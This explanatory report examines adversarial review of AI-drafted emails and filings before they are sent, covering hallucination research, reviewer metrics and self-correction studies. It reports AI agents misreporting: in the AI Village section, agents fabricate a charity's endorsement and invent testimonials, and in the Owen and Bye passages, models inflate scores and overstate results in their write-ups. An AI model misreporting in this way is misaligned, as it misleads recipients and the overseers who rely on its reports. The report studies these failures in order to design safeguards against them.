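# Adversarial Review of AI-Drafted Messages Before They Are Sent

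## Background: drafting, reviewing and sending

Adversarial review is a check on an AI-drafted message before it leaves the organisation. A second model, or the same model started afresh, is instructed to look for reasons the finished text is wrong. Organisations now use AI to write emails, reports, court filings and replies to patients. Some of these read well but contain a confident factual error, meaning a false or unsupported statement written with no sign of doubt.

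### From request to recipient

Most AI writing tools run on a large language model. The second International AI Safety Report (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) uses the term for a model that has learned from large amounts of text how to produce, translate or summarise it. Developers first train the model on billions or trillions of examples, from which it learns patterns of wording and a good deal of general knowledge. They then refine it, partly by rewarding the outputs that human raters prefer. The finished model generates text that fits the prompt it is given. It has no reliable access to an airline's fare rules or a patient's chart unless a developer has connected it to the right database or someone has pasted the relevant page into the prompt.

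A message starts with a request, such as a customer's question about a refund or an employee's two-line note about what a client needs to hear. Software combines the request, the earlier conversation and any records it can retrieve into a prompt, and a model, called the drafter in this role, writes a draft. The next step depends on the product. With an email assistant, an employee reads the draft, may edit it, and sends it. A website chatbot shows its text to the customer almost immediately.

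An AI agent can send a message itself, as one more use of a tool. An agent is a system, usually a language model with extra software around it, that pursues a goal by using tools such as a web browser, a memory store or an email account, with little or no human oversight. Bengio and colleagues warn that people have fewer chances to step in before an agent's failure does harm. *Muse Said He Was Home*, a Chatbots Behaving Badly blog commentary that relies on the seller's own account, describes a small example. The tech reviewer Matt Robb let Muse, Meta's personal agent, deal with buyers for a used keyboard he was selling. The agent accepted an offer, gave out Robb's address and, when the buyer wrote from outside the building, replied in Robb's name that he was home. Robb was out and did not know there was a buyer.

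An organisation can put a person back into this path by requiring their approval before each message is sent, which engineers call having a human in the loop. In this report, "human reviewer" means a person who checks drafts, and "reviewer" alone means a model that does so.

### External and high-stakes messages

An external message goes to somebody outside the organisation that sends it. It is high-stakes when the recipient will act on it, the sender has to answer for it, and nobody can take it back.

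Most discussions of the sender's responsibility go back to *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims decision by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal. Jake Moffatt's grandmother died on 11 November 2022. The same day, Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. It replied that a traveller could apply for the reduced rate within 90 days of the ticket's issue, even after flying, but the airline's policy excluded requests made after travel. Moffatt bought two one-way tickets at full price and spent the winter asking for a partial refund. In February 2023, an Air Canada representative conceded that the chatbot had used "misleading words" and wrote that the airline had noted the issue so it could update the chatbot.

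Before the tribunal, Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. Tribunal member Christopher Rivers disagreed, reasoning that the chatbot was part of the airline's website, that the airline was responsible for everything on the site, and that customers had no reason to double-check one part of it against another. Rivers found negligent misrepresentation and ordered the airline to pay $812.02, with interest and fees included. Rivers applied a broad standard, that a company must take reasonable care to ensure its statements are accurate and not misleading. Air Canada gave the tribunal no information about the nature of its chatbot, so the software may not have been a language model, but liability did not depend on whether it was.

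In the trade press, PYMNTS's *Courts to Companies* (2026) dates companies' legal exposure from the ruling. It adds that an invented policy has the same authority for customers as a real one when it arrives through a company's own support channel. Zweifel-Keegan's *The FTC says your company's agents are your problem* reports a similar view of responsibility from Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the US Federal Trade Commission. Ferguson compared an agent to a tool and said that nobody asks what to do about the tool when it does what someone told it to do. He made the remark at a public event in September 2026, amid a run of security incidents involving agents, and was not ruling on a wrong email.

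Email gives senders little ability to take a message back. Microsoft's support page for Outlook restricts recall to senders and recipients with work or school accounts in the same organisation, which rules out almost every external message. Microsoft's Exchange team has extended recall within an organisation to messages that the recipient has already opened, though by then the recipient may have acted. Petri's *Exchange Online to Add Cross-Tenant Message Recall with Admin-Controlled Trust* gives August 2026 as the planned start for recall between organisations, which works only where the receiving organisation's administrators have put the sender's organisation on an allow list. Senders still cannot recall a message to a customer with a personal account. The "undo send" button in Outlook.com delays sending by up to 30 seconds rather than recalling a sent message. Like review before sending,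 it depends on the message not having left yet.

### Second-pass review and its neighbours

Second-pass review is a separate check of a finished draft before it is sent. *Cross-Context Review* (Song, 2026) describes one version with four phases. In the production phase, a user and a model develop a text in one session, meaning one continuous conversation. The export phase keeps the text and discards the conversation. In the review phase, a new session receives the text with a prompt that asks about its facts, internal consistency, fitness for the setting, possible misreadings, and important omissions. In the integration phase, the findings are used to revise the text.

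After the review, a person or a rule must decide whether a finding justifies a hold, which stops the message until someone has settled the finding. Splitting the draft into claims also helps, because a reviewer can check each one separately as true or false. For example, "Your refund will arrive within ten days and you may keep the item" contains two claims, and either could be wrong on its own.

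Several other safeguards are similar to adversarial review. Many AI systems come with a filter that detects and blocks harmful content. These filters classify text by type, so one that looks for offensive content would have let through the answer Moffatt received, which was polite and helpful in tone. Air Canada planned to update its chatbot, which could protect later customers but came too late for Moffatt, who had already flown.

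Training the drafter to make fewer errors happens before review and affects every message. Bengio and colleagues describe fine-tuning, which here means further training for factual accuracy, and retrieval, in which the system fetches information from a database to support its answer. They conclude that such methods make failures less likely but usually do not eliminate them, and that even leading models still give confident wrong answers at significant rates. Review addresses the errors that remain in a particular draft before it is sent. Many current models also write out intermediate reasoning before they answer. This reasoning is part of drafting, because there is no finished draft to check yet.

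People have long used this idea. Song compares it to code review by a programmer who did not write the code, to peer review by scientists who did not run the experiment, and to editing. Banks have a stricter version, the maker-checker rule, under which one employee enters a transaction and another must approve it before it goes through. A reviewer whose findings can trigger a hold is partly like an editor, whose comments an author may be free to ignore, and partly like a checker, whose refusal stops the transaction.

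Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, argues that verification is only as useful as it is independent of whatever produced the text. This weakens the comparison with human review, because two sessions of one model differ only in their conversation, while two bank employees have separate memories, different training and, ideally, no shared interest in a bad transaction.

### Measuring a reviewer

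Suppose a draft contains 5 errors and a reviewer reports 4 findings. Two of the findings identify real errors, and the other 2 are false alarms, which flag something that was correct. The reviewer misses the remaining 3 errors.

The catch rate is the share of real errors that the reviewer finds, here 2 out of 5, or 40%. (Computer scientists usually call it recall, and medical researchers sensitivity.) Precision is the share of findings that are real errors, here 2 out of 4, or 50%. F1 combines the two into one score, their harmonic mean:

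$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times 0.40 \times 0.50}{0.40 + 0.50} \approx 0.44$$

So this reviewer has an F1 of 44%. The harmonic mean stays closer to the lower of the two numbers than an ordinary average does, which matters when a reviewer's catch rate and precision are far apart. For example, a reviewer that objects to all 50 claims in a draft where 5 are false has a catch rate of 100% and a precision of 10%. The ordinary average of the two is 55%, while F1 is 18%.

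F1 gives equal weight to catch rate and precision, which an organisation may well not want. A clinic answering a question about a drug dose can accept many false alarms to catch one more error, but a shop confirming delivery slots probably can't. F1 also doesn't help with a draft that has no errors, because there is nothing to catch and every finding is a false alarm.

Real reviewers can score well below the invented one. In the *Cross-Context Review* experiment, Song planted 5 errors in each of 30 texts and had Claude Opus 4.6 review them in fresh sessions. Reviews returned an average of 4.5 findings, of which 1.4 matched a planted error. The catch rate was 27.1%, precision 31.5% and F1 28.6%. The texts were Python functions, technical tutorials and presentation scripts, so the figures apply to letters and emails only by analogy.

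They also depend on how Song counted. A scoring function matched findings to planted errors by location, keywords and error type, so a genuine error that nobody had planted would have counted as a false alarm, and the true precision may be higher. However, planting exactly 5 errors in every text raised the measured precision, since an ordinary outgoing letter may have one or none. If the reviewer kept the same catch rate and still raised about 3 false alarms per text, its precision on drafts with one error each would drop to roughly 8%.

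### Four features of a review

Reviews of AI drafts can differ in four ways that are easy to confuse: whether the review takes place in a fresh session, whether it uses a different model, whether it draws on outside evidence, and whether the reviewer is told to find fault.

In fresh-session review, the reviewer sees the draft but not the conversation that produced it. The hope is that without the earlier reasoning, the model will be less inclined to defend the result. A reviewer can find some errors from the text alone, such as the addition error in the Moffatt decision. Rivers listed the two tickets at $794.98 and $845.38 but gave the total as $1,630.36, which is $10 too low. On that basis, Rivers marked down Moffatt's calculation, which had the right total.

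In cross-model review, a different model from the one that wrote the draft, typically from another developer, reviews it in the hope that it will catch errors the first model misses. Song cautions that using a model from another developer does not guarantee different training data or different errors.

An evidence check compares each claim with a record or source outside the draft. The airline chatbot's 90-day answer needed one because nothing in its wording was suspicious, and a new session or a different model without access to the airline's rules could at best have guessed whether it was right. The chatbot's own reply linked to the page with the real policy.

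A second-pass review is adversarial when the reviewer is told to look for reasons the draft is wrong, rather than just to assess it. This instruction probably raises both the catch rate and the number of false alarms, since a reviewer told to object can also object to correct statements.

A firm might adopt all of these together by sending its drafts to another developer's model, attaching the customer's file and telling the model to attack the text. If fewer errors then reach customers, the firm can't tell which change was responsible, or which one it could drop to save money. Experiments have the same problem. In *When Does a Second Model Help?*, some of the cross-model reviewers received the original request along with the text, while the fresh-session reviewer received only the text, so they differed in both model and information. The models also differed in capability, so Song does not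 attribute the results to the change of model alone.

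## Confident factual errors in AI-drafted messages

Researchers usually call a confident factual error a hallucination. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) uses the word for plausible falsehoods, some of which contradict the prompt and others the outside world. This definition is a little too narrow for messages, because a letter can also mislead with a fact that is out of date, or with true statements that leave out the one the recipient needed. Where a reviewer has to look depends on how the message differs from the evidence.

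### Kinds of error

Kalai and colleagues asked three popular chatbots for the title of Adam Kalai's doctoral dissertation and got three different titles, all wrong. ChatGPT's answer named the right university and was off by only one year, which makes it more convincing than DeepSeek's (Harvard, 2005) or Llama's (MIT, 2007). Court filings also contain invented facts. *Gemini 4 Carbon Hits 4.2% Hallucination Rate* (Voss, 2026) describes a sanctions order of more than $110,000 against attorneys who had submitted 15 nonexistent cases and eight fabricated quotations.

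A draft can misreport a real source by citing it for a claim it doesn't support. *New sources of inaccuracy?* (Shao, 2025) discusses an example from February 2025, when Google's AI Overview, the summary that appears with search results, cited as fact an April Fool's story about microscopic bees powering computers. A reviewer who checked only that the cited page existed would have missed the error.

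Some claims overstate what accurate evidence supports. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) gave leading models real work from Epoch AI, a research group that studies AI progress. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the limit on the tested models' output too low, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented those failures as a key finding about what the models could do, although its own faulty set-up had caused them.

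AI-drafted messages can state facts that were once correct but are now outdated, because a model's training data stop at some date and later changes are missing unless the prompt supplies them. If a shop cut its returns window from 60 days to 30 in the spring, a message drafted from older text may still promise 60. Epoch researchers Owen and Bye (2026) used this gap deliberately in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, testing whether models could match a recent research result that was absent from their training data.

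A draft can mislead by omission without containing a false sentence. Surge AI's *DAYJOB* (2026), a benchmark of tax work, includes a client named Anna who moved out of her condo in August 2024 and asked whether to close its sale in October 2026 or January 2027. An AI agent correctly answered that either date would meet the residence requirement for excluding up to $250,000 of gains from tax. The requirement is to have lived in the home for two of the five years before the sale, and the agent did not mention that Anna would stop meeting it around the end of August 2027. If the sale fell through, she would not know that a deadline was approaching. Axios' *AI is still getting things wrong, more confidently than ever* describes a Yale study in which AI-drafted medical notes often left out how long the patient had had symptoms. Splitting a draft into claims doesn't help catch such omissions, because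 every claim can pass.

### Lies and openly uncertain guesses

A lie requires an intention to deceive. Shao separates disinformation, which is intentional falsehood, from AI hallucinations, which arise without the model having beliefs or communicative goals of its own. Most drafting errors fit the description of hallucinations well enough, but some cases are harder to classify. In Owen and Bye's test, the transcripts show that both models recognised that repeating near-identical training runs would falsely inflate their scores, but repeated them anyway. Owen and Bye leave open whether this was intentional cheating, confusion or incoherent behaviour. The answer matters more to a developer trying to fix the model than to a reviewer in a fresh session, who must decide whether the draft's statements are true.

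An uncertain guess can be as wrong as a confident error, but its hedge gives the recipient a reason to check. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (Yona, Geva and Matias, 2026) proposes reserving the word "hallucination" for confident errors and treating appropriately hedged ones as hypotheses. Suppose Air Canada's chatbot had told Jake Moffatt that the refund window was probably 90 days but that the linked policy page was authoritative. The answer would still have been wrong, but Moffatt would have had a reason to open the link before buying. However, hedges are useful only if they vary with the model's confidence. A warning at the foot of every email that AI can make mistakes doesn't help the recipient identify which sentences to doubt.

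### Why fluent writing is a poor guide to truth

When a person writes a precise, well-organised letter about a refund, the reader can reasonably guess that the writer has looked at the file. The reader can't assume the same of a letter drafted by a language model, because of how the model learns. During pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text, it sees a great deal of fluent writing that isn't labelled true or false. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) explains that errors in spelling and matching parentheses disappear as models grow because both follow consistent rules, whereas arbitrary, rarely mentioned facts follow none. It compares learning such facts to predicting a pet's birthday from its photograph, which no algorithm could do, however advanced.

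A business letter combines a standard format with facts about one customer. A model can thoroughly learn the format, because the apology, the reference number and the promised date come in much the same order in thousands of letters. But the date a customer's refund will go out is a fact about that customer's account. A model without access to the account can still write a normal sentence promising the refund on the 14th, and the date makes the sentence look better researched.

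Later training can make the tone more confident than it should be. Kalai and colleagues reprint measurements of GPT-4's calibration, meaning how closely its stated or computed confidence matches the share of answers it gets right. GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions after pretraining and noticeably less so after reinforcement learning, the stage that rewards preferred outputs. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) lists a related explanation for hallucination, which is that training on human ratings favours agreement because raters prefer answers that agree with them. Dan Klein, a Berkeley professor and co-founder of an AI company, told Axios that these systems are "plausibility engines" rather than truth engines. Polished writing also makes readers less wary, though Shao cautions that the persuasive effect still needs direct testing.

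### How training and testing lead to errors

Kalai and colleagues give a more exact account, in two parts. In the mathematical part, which covers pretraining, they show that a model can learn to generate falsehoods even from text that contains none.

Take all the plausible replies a model might give and divide them into valid ones, $V$, and errors, $E$. Now set an apparently easier task: given one reply, decide whether it is valid. Half of the test items are valid replies from the training distribution and half are errors picked at random. Any language model can take this test. It labels a reply valid if it assigns the reply a probability above $1/|E|$, and an error otherwise. Kalai and colleagues prove that failure at this task carries over to writing:

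$$\text{err} \;\ge\; 2\,\text{err}_{\text{iiv}} \;-\; \frac{|V|}{|E|} \;-\; \delta$$

Here err is the probability that the model generates an error, and $\text{err}_{\text{iiv}}$ is its error rate on the "is it valid?" task. The ratio $|V|/|E|$ is small when there are many more wrong answers than right ones, as with a birthday, which has 364 wrong dates. The last term, $\delta$, measures miscalibration as the gap between the probability that the model gives to replies above the threshold and the probability they have in the training data. Ordinary pretraining pushes $\delta$ towards zero, since a model with a large gap could improve its training score by rescaling its probabilities. When the ratio and $\delta$ are both small, a model that gets 20% of the "is it valid?" task wrong must generate errors at least about 40% of the time.

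Birthdays and similar facts follow no pattern that would help a model judge whether a statement is valid, so its accuracy depends on how often each fact appears in the training data. Kalai and colleagues build on Alan Turing's idea that the share of things seen exactly once in a sample estimates how much remains unseen. If 20% of birthday facts occur exactly once in the training data, a model fresh from pretraining should get at least roughly 20% of birthdays wrong, though it will rarely miss Einstein's because that date appears so often. Much ordinary correspondence concerns facts that, like an obscure person's birthday, appear rarely if at all in training data, such as an order date or one charity's opinion of a piece of software. Putting the record into the prompt helps because the model no longer has to produce such facts from training.

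Errors can also have causes other than missing knowledge. DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 in ten separate trials when asked how many Ds are in DEEPSEEK, although the question contained the word. DeepSeek-R1, which works through intermediate steps, spelled the word out and counted correctly. Kalai and colleagues add that models can reproduce errors in their training text.

The second part of the argument is that later training does not remove the problem, because tuning a model to do well on most benchmarks, the standard tests on which developers compare models, trains it to guess. Most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong one or for "I don't know". If a guess has probability $p$ of being right, its expected score is $p$, and abstaining scores zero. Even guessing a birthday, with a 1 in 365 chance of being right, has a higher expected score than abstaining. Of ten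 popular benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues examined, nine used right-or-wrong scoring and gave no credit for abstaining.

OpenAI illustrates this with results from two of its 2025 models on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. The last column below gives a score per 100 questions, calculated from OpenAI's figures by subtracting one point for each wrong answer.

| Model | Right | Wrong | No answer | Score with penalty |
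|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% | −51 |
| gpt-5-thinking-mini | 22% | 26% | 52% | −4 |

Scoring by accuracy alone puts o4-mini slightly ahead of the model it is compared with, even though o4-mini gives almost three times as many wrong answers. Kalai and colleagues propose changing the scoring by stating a confidence target $t$ in each question's instructions. A wrong answer then loses $t/(1-t)$ points, so answering scores better on average than "I don't know" only when the chance of being right exceeds $t$. The penalty is one point at $t = 0.5$ and nine at $t = 0.9$. They want the main benchmarks to adopt this rule, because a few specialised honesty tests would have little influence alongside hundreds that reward guessing.

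This establishes an incentive but not how much of the error rate it explains. *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives the proposal some experimental support; its models adjust how often they refuse based on their own confidence scores. Even a small model with 4 billion parameters had confidence calibration comparable to that of leading models. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that their framework fits single questions best. It counts a biography as one error whether it contains one false statement or ten, and it cannot judge a reply whose correctness depends on something the user meant but did not write. Both problems are very common in emails.

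### The cost of saying "I don't know"

The main objection, from Yona and colleagues, is that a model may be unable to tell its good answers from its bad ones well enough to withhold the bad ones without also losing many good ones. Calibration does not guarantee that ability. A model that reports 60% confidence in every answer and is right 60% of the time is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help choose which answers to withhold.

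Yona and colleagues simulated a well-calibrated model that is wrong 25% of the time. Cutting its error rate to 5% meant discarding 52% of its correct answers. The size of the loss depends on how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, measured by the chance that a randomly chosen right answer gets a higher confidence score than a randomly chosen wrong one. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect separation. The simulated model had 0.71, and published values were mostly between 0.70 and 0.85. At 0.85 the loss would still be about 28%, and it becomes negligible only from about 0.95. Developers are often unwilling to give up so many useful answers, so their models go on answering.

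Kalai and colleagues deny that hallucinations are inevitable, and give the example of a system that answers from a question-and-answer database and a calculator, and otherwise replies "I don't know". They are right, but few people would want such a system to write their letters, so the example doesn't answer the objection. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* attributes a stronger claim of inevitability to Xu and colleagues, a proof that no language model can be free of hallucination on every possible input. An airline needs far less than that, only correct answers about its own fares.

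Abstention may also sacrifice less usefulness in drafting than these figures suggest. If a model writes "confirm the delivery date" where it would have got the date right, an employee can still look it up in a minute, whereas a public chatbot has nobody to fill the gap. Yona and colleagues prefer a middle course, in which the model answers but hedges in proportion to its uncertainty. They concede that this leaves the cases where a model is confident and wrong, and in those cases its confidence gives a reviewer no warning.

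### The AI Village emails

The best-documented case of agents sending such errors to outsiders comes from the AI Village, a long-running project in which agents based on leading models pursue open-ended goals, each with its own computer and internet access. Tekofsky, in *What Do We Tell the Humans?*, reports that over two weeks four Claude models tried to send about 300 emails to charities and game journalists. Most contained factual errors. The agents had also invented most of the addresses, so only a few dozen emails reached anyone.

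The charity emails began with an instruction to reduce global poverty as much as possible. Claude Opus 4.1 built a tool to check whether people were eligible for benefits, and the Claude agents started promoting it. One charity, Heifer International, answered. Two of its representatives wrote separately, one to Opus 4.1 and one to Claude Sonnet 4.5, and both declined.

Opus 4.1 interpreted Heifer's refusal correctly. Sonnet 4.5 reasoned that because Heifer had "politely declined but engaged with our outreach", it must have read and reviewed the tool. It told the other agents that Heifer had declined but had also "validated" the tool, and that this amounted to "social proof", a marketing term for evidence that others approve of a product. The agents' claims became more exaggerated over dozens of emails. Sonnet 4.5 wrote that Heifer found the tool valuable, and told another charity, GiveDirectly,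 that Heifer had tested the tool's loading speed, when the tester had been o3, an OpenAI model in the Village. Claude Haiku 4.5 claimed that Heifer had fully adopted the tool and that one or two more charities were joining. Claude Sonnet 3.7 claimed that Heifer had praised the tool's potential in addiction recovery programmes.

Opus 4.1 had itself received a clear refusal, yet it described the tool as "Heifer International validated and deploying globally". Its memory, a set of notes included in every prompt, contained both the refusal and Sonnet 4.5's claim of social proof. Tekofsky found no stated plan to lie or exaggerate in the agents' reasoning, and suggests that something like doublethink is the most obvious explanation. The case shows at least that a drafter may fail to use the correct record even when it is in the prompt. An evidence check that compared the claim with Heifer's actual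 reply would have revealed the contradiction.

A second batch of emails also contained false claims, this time without an initial misreading like Sonnet 4.5's to explain them. The agents had built a daily puzzle game and wrote to journalists and podcast hosts about it. Most agents were accurate at first and started making things up after five to ten emails, although Sonnet 4.5 said from the start that it had followed one games channel "for years". Haiku 4.5 wrote that major healthcare organisations were using the game, and Opus 4.1 wrote that many teachers were. Sonnet 3.7 included testimonials and user numbers. Its reasoning at that point contained only a note about growth figures "to demonstrate relevance".

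Other developers' models sent too few emails for a fair comparison. GPT-5 sent seven, with similar exaggerations, and Gemini 2.5 Pro sent seven that were accurate. Tekofsky also gives examples but doesn't count the errors per email, so the case doesn't provide an error rate. The project has since told its agents not to send unsolicited email.

### Whether newer models have outgrown the problem

Developers have replaced the Village's models with much more capable ones, and measured error rates have fallen. Voss reports that in November 2026 Gemini 4 Carbon, an unreleased Google model, had a hallucination rate of 4.2% on AA-Omniscience v1.1, a benchmark of factual questions. This was the lowest rate among models that answered at least 45% of the questions correctly. Scoring has also moved in the direction Kalai and colleagues wanted. Artificial Analysis (2026), which runs the benchmark, now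 gives avoiding hallucination 5% of the weight in its main index of model ability, though accuracy on the same questions gets 10%.

The 4.2% is the best result among fairly knowledgeable models, so it is no guide to how a particular company's drafting model will perform. Hallucination rates also depend heavily on the denominator. In the SimpleQA results above, gpt-5-thinking-mini was wrong on 26% of all questions, which is 33% of those it got wrong or didn't answer and 54% of those it tried to answer. More accurate models don't necessarily hallucinate less. *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* found no positive correlation between accuracy and hallucination rates or calibration for several leading models, and treats avoiding hallucination as a separate ability.

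Even a low error rate per claim adds up over a whole message. If each of ten claims in an email independently has a 1% chance of being wrong, the email has a $1 - 0.99^{10}$, or about 9.6%, chance of containing at least one error. Real errors are less independent. In the Village, one misreading spread through dozens of emails, while other messages from an equally fallible drafter may have no errors. Errors also keep reaching recipients. Voss cites a public tracker that had found 1,598 US court cases involving AI-fabricated citations by June 2026, up from roughly 200 a year earlier. Wider use of AI and closer attention from judges could explain much of that rise, and some of the filings probably came from older models.

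Short factual questions don't test for errors of judgement, and the evidence from longer work is less encouraging. Owen and Bye gave GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each 3,000 hours of computing on specialised chips to invent a training method as good as a recent human one. Sol's method achieved 15% of the human method's gain, after an adjustment for its slower training, and Fable 5's achieved no real improvement. Both models' write-ups made the results look better than they were. Repeated training runs had made a high score by chance more likely, but Fable 5 mentioned them only in passing, for some of the measures, and Sol left them out. Both write-ups described their new mechanisms in detail, although the mechanisms had little effect, and barely acknowledged the earlier work behind them.

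GPT-6 Astra, a newer model, did better on the task by partly rebuilding the human method, which it had probably encountered in training. It searched the code for the method's name but did not mention the method in its write-up. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, November 2026) found that none of six models, including the two in the title, met Epoch's standard for employees on Epoch's own work tasks. That standard covers much more than truth, so the result is not a rate of factual errors.

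Owen and Bye's test was a research assignment, which leaves more room for exaggeration than a note confirming a delivery slot. But as in the Village emails, the agents had a goal that a more impressive account would serve, and the errors mostly favoured that goal. An AI drafting sales letters or progress reports to clients is in a similar position. Owen and Bye judged that the write-ups "weren't directly untrue", so a reviewer who checked only whether each sentence was false could have passed them.

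## Can a model catch errors in its own draft?

The simplest way to review a finished draft is to give it back to the model that wrote it and ask what is wrong. This requires no database or model from another developer. But it seems odd that a model able to recognise an invented refund date would have written it in the first place. *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) raised the same puzzle about reasoning problems. Supporters of self-review can reply that checking a claim is easier than producing it, that a reviewer has only one job, and that a model knows more than it used while drafting. Each reply is partly true, but they don't hold for much of what goes into letters and emails.

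### Checking a claim and writing one

Researchers call the difference in difficulty between producing an answer and checking one the generation-verification gap. Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) measured it in *The Future of Facts* by training eight open models on invented facts, such as the cure for a made-up disease. The models learned to confirm a fact before they could supply it. When later training on other material made them forget, they lost the ability to supply facts faster than the ability to confirm them.

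The gap also appears with real facts. When Davidson and colleagues asked GPT-5.4 for the final scores of basketball games from around 2013, it was right half the time. When they showed it scores instead, it accepted 80% of the correct ones and rejected 88% of the wrong ones. A reviewer this accurate would catch many errors of recall. However, the wrong scores in this test came from the experimenters, whereas a model reviewing its own draft has to catch a wrong score that was likely enough for it to write.

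The advantage disappears for rare facts. When the training data has too little about a fact, a model can neither supply it nor confirm it, and a customer's order date is probably not in the data at all. When a fact had changed and the open models were trained on the new answer, they gave that answer when asked but still confirmed the old one too. If a shop has cut its returns window from 60 days to 30, a reviewer trained this way might approve a draft that gives either number. More reasoning effort did not improve overall checking accuracy, and it made OpenAI's models more likely to accept both true and false statements.

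Some sentences are harder to check than to write. *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (2025) explains why. If a question has a single right answer, a model that can write it can also check a proposed answer by comparing the two. When there are many right answers, the writer needs only one, but the checker has to judge whichever answer the writer chose. A drafter can decide in a second to include "No other customer has reported this fault", but a reviewer needs every complaint the company has received to check it.

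Work on mathematical proofs seems more encouraging. In *Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025), three leading models of the time wrote proofs for olympiad-style problems, and experts graded all 1,860 steps. Each model then graded its own steps. On most problems, the share of steps that the models graded the same way as the experts was larger than the share they had written correctly. Pandit and colleagues take this as a sign that checking a proof tends to be easier than writing one. But this is a low standard. A model that approved every step would agree with the experts on exactly the correct steps, so its two shares would be equal. To do better, it only has to flag more wrong steps than correct ones. Many of the weaker models in the wider test came close to approving everything.

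### One job or several

A drafter has to settle tone, length, order and facts together, while a reviewer only has to look for errors. This narrower task helps most when the text can be split into separate claims. *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?* (Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a model that lists politicians born in New York and then checks each name separately. An order confirmation can be split up in much the same way.

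Other errors take more work to find. In Song's *Cross-Context Review* experiment, reviews in a fresh session caught 48% of the planted factual errors, but only 19% of the omissions and 13% of the errors that would make a text fail in its intended setting. To notice that Anna's tax advice lacks a deadline, a reviewer has to work out what complete advice would contain, which is much of the work of writing it.

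Checking a text piece by piece does not help every model. Pandit and colleagues asked models to find the first error in a proof, either directly or by judging every step. They scored the models out of 100, rewarding them for both catching errors and passing correct work. Judging every step raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's score from 52 to 63 but lowered a smaller ByteDance model's score from 45 to 34.

### Early tests of self-correction

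GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 became less accurate after reviewing their own answers in tests by Huang and colleagues. The tests examined an idea popular in 2023, that a second look helps a model use knowledge it missed the first time. Each model answered a question, reviewed its answer, and answered again. GPT-4's accuracy on school mathematics fell from 95.5% to 91.5% after one round of review and 89.0% after two. GPT-3.5's accuracy fell from 75.8% to 38.1% on common-sense questions, where the wrong options often looked relevant enough that the model abandoned a right answer.

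Earlier researchers had reported gains because they used the correct answers to decide when the model should stop revising. With that help, GPT-3.5 answered 89.7% of the same common-sense questions correctly. A company checking an email before sending it has no correct answer to compare it with. Huang and colleagues concluded that the models could not properly judge whether their own reasoning was correct.

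Huang and colleagues also found a flaw in an earlier study that asked a model to write text using a given set of words. Self-correction had raised the score from 44.0 to 67.0, but the first prompt had left out instructions that the reviewer received. When Huang and colleagues wrote a better first prompt, the model scored 81.8 on its first attempt, and self-correction lowered this to 75.1. The same could easily happen with emails. If the review prompt contains "do not promise a date unless the record gives one", the drafting prompt should contain it too.

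Kamoi and colleagues found similar flaws across the literature. They concluded that no earlier work had reliably shown a model correcting itself through prompting alone on general tasks, although this could work where checking was exceptionally easy, and reliable outside feedback helped. They identified finding the error as the bottleneck. *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them* (2023) makes the same point in its title, though the correction it describes depends on someone showing the model where the error is. *Language Models Steer on Injected Uncertainty Tokens, but Fail to Self-Monitor* (2026) found that four fairly small open models solved fewer than 40% of the problems even when shown where the error was.

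Most of these experiments are harsher than review before sending, because they make the model replace its answer. A mistaken objection wastes someone's time if the reviewer only reports findings, but it can put a new error into the message if software feeds the findings straight back into the draft.

### Self-correction in newer models

More recent models lose less accuracy when they revise their answers, and some improve. *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues, 2026) tested five of them, including Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5. The clearest gains came on logic puzzles that require finding true-or-false values to satisfy a formula. Solutions to these puzzles are hard to find but simple to check, and reviewing the answers removed about 66% of the errors, averaged over the models.

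Results on reasoning questions were mixed. On one multiple-choice benchmark, Claude Haiku 4.5 changed 12.75% of all answers from wrong to right and 13.25% from right to wrong. It had first answered 35% correctly, so it lost more than a third of its correct answers. Gemini 3 Pro gained 1 to 1.5 percentage points on the same benchmark. In *AstroAlertBench* (2026), a test of classifying astronomical images, Claude Opus 4.7 corrected some answers on a second pass without changing any right answers to wrong ones, while GPT-5.4 did change some. Stav and colleagues did not test long-form writing, so applying any of these results to correspondence is an extrapolation.

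Self-review may also help less when the drafter is better. *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026) tested three models. The most accurate, a DeepSeek model that answered 94% of questions correctly, corrected 16.7% of its own errors, while the other two corrected 26.8% and 29.1%. Three models, some of them old, are too few to establish a rule, but the errors a strong model still makes could plausibly be the hardest for it to detect.

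### How models judge their own text

A model may also review its own work too leniently. *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (2024) found that three models could recognise their own text more often than chance, and that the better a model recognised its text, the more it favoured it. Such results are hard to interpret, since a model may prefer its own answers because they are better. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) argues that many early tests did not separate bias from justified preference. In such tests, a strong model whose answers were always better than a weak model's would look biased for correctly preferring them.

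Wataoka and Takahashi (2024), in *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, offer a simpler explanation. They found that models rated text with low perplexity, meaning text the model can easily predict, higher than people did, whether or not the model had written it. If they are right, reviewing the draft in a new session does not remove the bias, because the wording is just as predictable to the model there.

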